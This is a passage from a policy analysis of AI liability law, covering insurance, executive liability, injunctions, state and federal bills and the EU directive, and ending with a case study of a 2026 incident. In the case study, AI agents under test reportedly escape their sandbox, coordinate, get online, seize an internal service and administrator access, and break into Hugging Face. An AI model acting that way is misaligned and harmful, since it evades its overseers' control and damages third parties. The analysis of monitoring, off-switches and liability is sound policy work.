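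Bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, so a liability cap need not favor them. If a developer with $20 billion causes $150 billion of damage, its victims share at most $20 billion. With a $100 billion cap and compulsory insurance up to that amount, they would share $100 billion. The developer would also pay for more of the risk through its premiums.

Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it might only make them build or release less. With a $200 billion cap, the 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would add $2 million to the developer's expected liability, but the expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. The developer would therefore not pay for 98 per cent of the risk. Trout worries that higher premiums would discourage useful innovation, whereas Aguirre wants liability to hold companies back. For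 risks too large for any insurer, Trout would rely on the government.

Compulsory insurance could also counteract overconfidence. The developers that most underestimate the risk may be the most successful, because they move fastest. A premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill the company must pay now, based on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Weil supports compulsory insurance for the same reason, and would require more cover for more dangerous systems, with separate policies for training and deployment. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy couldn't go ahead.

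### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this problem, for example by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have charged too little in order to win business or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

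The nuclear industry is one of the better examples. American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of liability insurance to American reactors, sends specialist engineers to inspect them. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

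Trout wants a similar mutual for the few leading AI developers. It would cover only catastrophes, because customers and ordinary liability already punish companies for many smaller failures. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers that cover only the company that owns them, because they leave the risk with that company. A mutual would make rivals share the cost of one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to inspect the others. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an early seller of AI insurance, though it didn't fund the 2025 research.

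Nuclear reactors are an imperfect comparison for AI. A reactor stays in one place and its physics is well understood, but an AI model can run as thousands of copies and gain new abilities from an update. Nuclear operators also need a government licence, so their insurers don't have to do all the regulating. Trout accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

### What insurers offer now

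Insurers are moving away from this kind of cover. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most existing policies probably still cover such damage because insurers never thought to exclude it.

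*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to a business's general liability policy. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work. An insurer that files for a clause may never use it, so the effect won't be clear until businesses renew their policies. Many customers may not notice a new exclusion, because most haven't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

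A few insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re evaluated and insures an AI mortgage-screening tool, and Beazley asks customers how they manage their AI before covering them. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The largest developers can buy more insurance, but nowhere near enough for a catastrophe. Semafor relayed disputed figures suggesting that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, partly from its own funds. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for large AI-related losses, as Zeballos-Roig reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*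 (2026).

Insurers have good reasons for caution. CSIS applies a standard nine-part test of insurability and finds that generative AI clearly fails three parts. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody has reliable figures on how often losses occur, and insurers can't see how their customers use AI. One faulty model could also cause many losses at once, whereas a fire insurer can spread its risk over many separate buildings.

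If a law required $200 billion of cover, developers would need almost 700 times the most that OpenAI is reported to have. Unless they formed a mutual insurer or got government support, the requirement would amount to a ban. CSIS, which wants companies to adopt AI faster, recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed independent auditors and, later, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, like Price-Anderson. The database and audits would be useful even without compulsory insurance, because courts and regulators need the same information.

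### Making executives personally liable

Aguirre proposes personal and criminal liability for executives, which could deter them even when damages against the company can't. No executive could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but a chief executive could still go to prison if the company went bankrupt.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally in June, along with five OpenAI entities. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks damages, a court order and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Because the case is civil, Altman doesn't face prison in it.

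Insurance can weaken personal liability, because companies usually buy coverage for their directors and officers that can shift ordinary damages to an insurer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that this insurance is getting more expensive for Anthropic. Insurers generally don't cover deliberate crimes, so the criminal penalties are harder to pass on.

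Aguirre's version also brings back the problem of proving fault, since a prosecutor or victim would have to show what the executive knew or recklessly ignored. Executives might respond by avoiding written warnings. American food and drug law is stricter. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation. A similar rule for AI would give executives less reason to stay ignorant of risks, but it could punish them for failures they had little chance of preventing.

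Neither version adds much deterrence against human extinction. An executive who would die in the catastrophe already has a strong reason to prevent it, so the main danger is that the executive wrongly thinks the system is safe. An independent insurer or regulator is more likely to correct that mistake than a threat of prison is.

### Stopping an activity before the harm

A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a company to stop doing something dangerous. Unlike damages, an injunction can prevent a catastrophe, and it works however little money the company has. Aguirre wants legislation to specify when a judge may halt the development of a high-risk system. Without such a law, a plaintiff generally has to persuade the judge that serious harm is likely, that money couldn't repair it, and that stopping the activity would do less harm than letting it continue. It is easy to show that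 money couldn't repair a catastrophe, but much harder to prove that one is likely.

In September 2026 Florida asked for such an order in its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the order would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The request was still pending in mid-November.

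On 12 November, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed a broader suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

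The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices but doesn't let private plaintiffs collect damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
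- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public rights such as health and safety.

Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association, so this part of the suit may well succeed.

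Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, as evidence of danger, that AI agents recently gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also cites Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which is useful evidence that money couldn't repair the harm.

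The claims about hacking look strongest, because they concern specific events and existing laws against computer intrusion. The claim against developing AGI depends more on the nuisance argument and on predictions, because no existing law bans that development. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". But his estimate covers AI as a whole, so it is weak evidence of the danger of any one company's next model.

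The court would also have to define "more capable" precisely enough for the companies to know when they had broken the order. A judge might find it easier to require better containment or independent testing. Even the full order would bind only the defendants, so Chinese developers and other American companies could carry on.

As of mid-November, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled. A final judgment could take years, so if the danger is as close as the nonprofits believe, a temporary order would matter most. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company that slowed down under a court order would have a much better defense against that accusation than one that had agreed with its rivals to slow down.

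## What legislatures have proposed and enacted

Aguirre proposes tying liability to the combination of autonomy, generality and capability. As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union does this. Legislators have considered several other rules, which differ in which systems and harms they cover, what a victim has to prove and what excuses the developer.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

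Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a July 2026 model bill from the institute Aguirre co-founded, is the text closest to his rule. It has no legal force until a state adopts it. The act would apply to developers that have carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and control a frontier model. To qualify as a frontier model, a system must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and to cause a catastrophe.

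These are tests of generality and capability, though any current chatbot would pass the first. Autonomy appears only in a clause that stops developers from arguing that the model acted on its own. The act would therefore cover a chatbot that never acts alone but can explain how to make a weapon. It exempts models built and used for one well-defined task in a constrained setting, so a specialised tool for designing viruses might not be covered.

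The compute test applies to the developer's training runs, not to the model that caused the harm. A company that has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run would be liable for its smaller models too. But Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without a run that large, and the act would not apply to such a company. The bill puts the figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own, and a lower one would be safer.

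The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths need not come from one event. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 100 people in separate incidents over a year, the developer would be strictly liable for all of the deaths, but if it killed 99, none of the families could use the act. A family might also be unable to find out how many other people had died.

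Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, including the maker of the original model and any frontier developer that fine-tuned it. Independent companies that host or deploy the model would be exempt from this rule, though victims could still sue them under ordinary law. Aguirre would make these companies jointly and severally liable too. The act has no safe harbour, so a developer could be liable even with an approved safety case.

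The act's general rule would make developers liable for all catastrophic harm, with no time limit. A separate rule would make a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of it within five years. This second rule looks like a concession to open developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, but the text doesn't specify which rule would apply after five years.

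Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the institute's other model bill, would cover much smaller harms because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The victim would have to prove that the model was defective, however. The bill would apply to any company that controls a frontier model, even one that has never exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

Autonomy matters much more in this bill, because a court would ask whether the controls suited the way the model operated:

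- If a person directs the model, that person should be able to approve each action or output.
- If a person supervises it, that person should be able to watch and intervene in real time.
- If it works alone within set bounds, the developer should have specified those bounds in advance, and someone should be monitoring it and able to stop it.

A control that people can't realistically use would not protect the developer. This would help address cases where an employee clicks "approve" on hundreds of actions an hour. The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm, but routine fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration. Distributors and deployers could also be jointly liable.

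### Judging the model's conduct or the developer's care

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (A8833, 2025) would make developers strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using the model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, regardless of their autonomy, generality or capability. By Kaplan's figures, it would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

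The victim would have to show that the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind did it. Liability would also require that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. This test comes close to an autonomy trigger, but it depends on what happened in one incident, not on what the system can do.

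The condition could weaken the bill over time. As people hear about more break-ins by AI agents, a developer can more easily argue that its customer should have foreseen one. If that argument succeeded, the developer would escape strict liability, and the victim would have to sue someone for negligence.

A developer would also have a defence if the model had been as careful as people who do the same job. If a hospital's model missed a tumour that competent radiologists would also have missed, the patient would get nothing, even though the bill describes the liability as strict. The developer would be liable only if the model's conduct fell below that human standard, regardless of how careful the developer had been. This is close to vicarious liability, and is similarly hard to apply to general agents that have no human counterpart.

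BillTrack50's *NY A08833* lists the bill's last action as referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026. The bill will lapse at the end of the year unless it passes.

The Vermont General Assembly's H.792, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), is mainly a negligence bill. It sets no compute threshold and covers all generative AI, along with "high-impact" systems such as those used in vehicles, medical devices or decisions about jobs and credit. A system can also count as high-impact if someone could easily modify it to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten public safety, which resembles Aguirre's test for capabilities that a user can add later.

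The bill would let victims claim for financial, reputational and emotional harm as well as injury and property damage. For a design defect, they would have to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that a practical, safer design existed. The bill also requires them to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable uses, presumably a drafting error for "failed to account for".

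Vermont's safe harbour would create a presumption that the product wasn't defective. To get it, a developer would have to test and audit the system according to industry best practice, reduce foreseeable risks, disclose them and keep a data sheet for the state's attorney general. Extra conditions would apply to products that children are likely to use. The presumption would give developers a reason to do this work, but a victim could rebut it with evidence. The industry would largely write its own standard. The bill's planned start date was 1 July 2026. If it did not pass in the 2025–26 session, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

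### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue AI developers in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it that September. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced.

Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, including a spam filter. A victim could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer would be liable however careful it had been. For careless design, a jury could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that usually results from one, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

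A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. Complying with safety regulations would help its defence but not guarantee success. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, as a foreign developer might be, the victim could instead sue the company that deployed the system, even if that company had done nothing wrong.

Supporters quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee argue that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the act would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which may be unfair to companies that could not have known the rule.

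A more recent state bill, New Jersey's A5607, would classify chatbots as products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, as Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The bill was still in committee in mid-November. New York's bill protects only people who weren't using the model, so a state that wanted to protect both users and non-users would need parts of both bills.

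### Illinois's proposed shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would reduce developers' liability for "critical harm" from models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of compute to train. A developer would not be liable if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model's safety tests.

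Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that does something criminal with "no meaningful human intervention". These figures are almost the same as the ARCH Act's, so the same disaster could bring strict liability in only one of the two states.

Strangely, the shield could let a careless developer owe less when its agent does more damage. If the agent committed a cybercrime on its own and destroyed $900 million of property, the owners could sue for negligence, but if it destroyed $1.1 billion, the developer would owe nothing. The shield would not apply if a person had directed the same attack. The bill would therefore make developers less liable when their systems act alone, whereas Aguirre would make them more liable.

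Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on behalf of OpenAI and, according to PPC Land, argued that inconsistent state rules could cause friction without improving safety much. A better argument for giving developers some protection is that they can't buy enough insurance for losses of this size, but Trout's plan for capped liability and compulsory insurance would deal with that and still pay victims.

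Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and Weil objected that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. Most of Aguirre's safe harbours require outside approval, but the bill would let developers write their own protocols and redact parts of the published versions.

OpenAI changed its position in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a report that Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate the company did not support the liability shield and had said nothing about it when backing the bill. On 22 May the bill went back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and it had not moved since.

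### Two accidents under six bills

The marketing firm's agent caused $2 million in losses when it wiped a dental supplier's servers. Suppose a similar agent attacks thousands of companies unprompted and destroys $1.2 billion of equipment. In both cases, training the model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $200 million, and the developer published the required report, and published and followed a safety protocol. The table shows when the developer would have to pay.

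| Bill | $2 million break-in | $1.2 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Not under this act, because the harm is too small | Always |
| Institute's product liability bill | If the agent was defective, for example because it had no effective limits on which computers it could use | Same |
| New York A8833 | If the customer could not reasonably have anticipated the break-in | Same |
| Vermont H.792 | If careless design caused the harm and a safer design was practical | Same |
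| AI LEAD Act | If the design was careless or the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous | Same |
| Illinois SB 3444 | According to existing law | Only if it acted intentionally or recklessly |

The ARCH Act would not change the dental supplier's legal position, even though small accidents are far more common than catastrophes and developers can learn from them before a catastrophe happens. A state could pass both of the institute's bills, since each leaves other claims in place.

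### Laws in force

California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. If someone sues a company that developed, modified or used AI, the company may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every kind of AI and harm, but it does not create a new ground for suing. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

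AB 316 probably matters most where a company would have blamed the agent as an independent wrongdoer. In the dental supplier's case, the developer could not defend itself just by saying that the agent chose to break in. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen this particular behaviour. The argument about foreseeability is close to the one the law forbids, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

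California, New York and Illinois also have safety laws for frontier developers, but they mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 lost liability provisions before it was enacted, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first of the three to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private suits, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's, according to WSGR Data Advisor. A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence lawsuit and cite as evidence a published safety protocol or an auditor's finding that the company hadn't followed it.

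The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies through each member state's own law to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account whether it can keep learning.

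The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, the court presumes a defect. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, so the dental supplier would get nothing. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It generally gives the maker a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. An AI developer could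 use this defence for behaviour that nobody knew how to detect, and strict liability would help victims most in those cases.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who sued for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National negligence law therefore still governs most claims outside the product rules, including the dental supplier's.

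### What federal pre-emption would change

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In March 2026 the White House asked it to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state borders and affects national security. Companies worry that one state's legislature could in effect set the rule for the whole country. The ARCH Act, for example, would apply even to harm outside the state, as long as someone could use the model from within it.

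A draft House bill by Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft's effect depends on whether liability rules count as such laws.

The ARCH Act would be most at risk because it declares the development and training of frontier models abnormally dangerous. New York's A8833 would also be at risk, since it applies only to companies that train very large models. AB 316 is more likely to survive because it also applies to companies that merely use AI, and it affects only what they can argue in court. Courts could probably keep applying ordinary negligence law, which doesn't target AI, and might even extend the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to AI, unless Congress displaced court-made law too.

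If Congress did displace state law, victims would have only the claims that federal law gave them. The contents list of the U.S. House draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* includes transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection, but no section on compensation, so for three years victims might have had no one to sue.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader bill that would override state AI laws, give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. No text was public at the time. The duty might work like a national negligence rule if victims could sue over a breach, but it would not compensate them if only the government could enforce it.

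The AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it, and would let states give victims stronger protection. New York could therefore still pass A8833.

Other members of Congress want new federal liability for AI agents. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In October, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Combined with her earlier draft, it could replace some of the state claims that pre-emption removed. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

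## How the two instruments fit together, tested on a 2026 incident

The American liability bills that mention compute use it only to define which developers or models they cover. Aguirre's plan links the two instruments more closely by using a model's FLOP total to help determine both whether the model is legal and how strictly its developer is liable. Suppose a company builds three systems that are all highly autonomous, general and capable. One trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could qualify for the low-compute safe harbour, so an injured person would have to prove fault. One trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be legal, but the company would be strictly liable for it unless it had an approved safety case. One trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be illegal even if it never hurt anyone.

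A company just above the safe harbour limit would have a reason to underreport its computation, and signed records from its chips would make that harder. A victim could use the same records in court to challenge the company's claim to the safe harbour. The records would show how much computation a model used but not what the model did, so the court would still need the agent's own log.

Licences could also help enforce an injunction. If a judge ordered a halt and the company ignored it, whoever signs the licences for its chips could stop signing them.

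A compute limit applies before anyone gets hurt, but it also stops harmless projects and allows everything below it. Liability covers smaller systems too, but it prevents harm only if the prospect of paying damages makes companies more careful. Aguirre doesn't consider liability the right final mechanism for preventing large-scale risk. In Keep the Future Human, he argues that AI will need comprehensive regulation, as every other major industry that endangers the public does. He also expects compute limits to weaken over time, so both instruments are partly stopgaps.

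### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured how well several models could hack, with some of the company's usual safeguards switched off. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

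The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then looked for answers to their test. Nobody told them to attack another company. The dates below come from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message system and reaching the internet without permission |
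| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
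| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI therefore learned of its role a week after the break-in ended. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether its own data had been affected.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's later technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of another company, Modal. Nobody was physically hurt, but the agents probably had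 enough access to do far more damage.

### Would a 10²⁷ FLOP limit have applied?

The research model probably didn't exceed Aguirre's limit on training compute. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give the training compute of either. The research group Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is half of Aguirre's limit. Sacks's figure for leading models was roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about equal to the limit.

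Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left the incident unregulated, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His statement suggests that the research model used less than a tenth of Aguirre's limit, but it is weak evidence because he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

A limit that fell each year might have applied to the research model. If governments had adopted Aguirre's limit in March 2025 and divided it by six each year, it would have been about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by May 2026, when OpenAI began the training runs that produced the model. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly have prevented OpenAI from training the model.

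The speed limit wouldn't have helped, even though Aguirre's definition would count the cooperating agents as one system. The nonprofit that later sued OpenAI described hundreds of rogue agents. Even if 500 of them had each used a server with eight H100s at top speed, together they would have reached only 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 4 per cent of the limit. Slow connections between groups of chips wouldn't have stopped them either, because the agents were exchanging short messages and files rather than training a model together.

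### Could an off-switch have acted in time?

Suppose all of OpenAI's chips had needed a new licence every day. If a regulator had refused to renew the licences on 20 July, the chips would have stopped by 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended.

The refusal could still have prevented further trouble. OpenAI didn't fully stop the research model until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. Stopping every chip would have stopped that version too, but it would also have shut down ChatGPT if the same licences covered the chips that serve customers.

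A regulator who had acted on the 27 June alert could have stopped the agents by the next day, almost two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. But the regulator would have relied on OpenAI to report the alert, and OpenAI's own staff didn't think the test needed to stop. OpenAI could have stopped the test without any special hardware, so the main problem was its failure to recognise the danger.

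OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That might have been enough time for a daily licence to expire, provided the regulator learned of the alert immediately. An internal switch is faster. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

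A licence is more useful when a developer refuses to stop or has lost control of its computers. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If the keys for signing licences had been on that cluster, the agents might have been able to renew their own permission to run. A regulator should therefore keep the keys outside the developer's network.

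### Who would pay?

Under a negligence rule, Hugging Face would have a good case that OpenAI was careless. As an analysis in Lawfare explains, a developer can be liable for negligence in developing or storing a model as well as in releasing it. OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and it didn't run its reasoning monitors on those tests. The 898 test tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings in ways that resembled its later behaviour.

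OpenAI could answer that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. It could also argue that Hugging Face shared the blame because its own systems had flaws. But OpenAI's findings, along with the earlier warning from its monitors, would help Hugging Face prove causation. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test.

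Hugging Face would have more trouble recovering its losses. It had to investigate the break-in and replace credentials, and tort law generally doesn't compensate such costs when nothing physical is damaged. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to economic harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, as the model seems to have done in this break-in.

Porcaro calls the incident a "perfect example" for strict liability, but the existing rule has the same problem with losses that aren't physical. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts that regard AI as socially useful probably won't impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

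Aguirre's statute would make OpenAI strictly liable if the system counted as highly autonomous, general and capable. A cloud company that hosted the agents could be jointly liable. But Hugging Face might still recover little unless the statute covered data theft and investigation costs. OpenAI might escape strict liability through the safe harbour for low-compute systems. If McCandlish's remark is right and the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it could qualify at the highest threshold Aguirre allows. The 500 agents in the speed calculation would also fall below the harbour's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The incident therefore adds to the case for denying the harbour to systems that tests show are highly autonomous, general and capable.

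Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), that sued OpenAI in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. LASST wants a court order to prevent another break-in. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

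California's AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own, but LASST still has to prove that the company acted knowingly. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out a similar difficulty with federal computer-crime law, which requires intent, since nobody at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings in May and June support that claim, though OpenAI could have known that its agents had misbehaved inside the company without knowing that they would attack someone else.

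### Too little harm, and an unreleased model

The break-in fell far below the ARCH Act's thresholds, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, so the act wouldn't have made OpenAI strictly liable. Weil would have courts add punitive damages for smaller harms like this one, but they could do so only if Hugging Face first won its case.

Laws that require developers to report incidents also set high thresholds. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve actual injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, which must be reported only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

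KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena think that exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to make models deceive it. They see the law's requirement of an increase in catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacle to requiring a report. A regulator might need the report to judge that risk, so it makes little sense to demand proof of the risk first.

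OpenAI had never released the research model, which matters a great deal under some laws. Strict product liability, for example, generally wouldn't apply. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models still in testing. Whether a model has been released makes no difference under ordinary negligence law or Aguirre's compute limit, and his safety tiers would require approval before training began.

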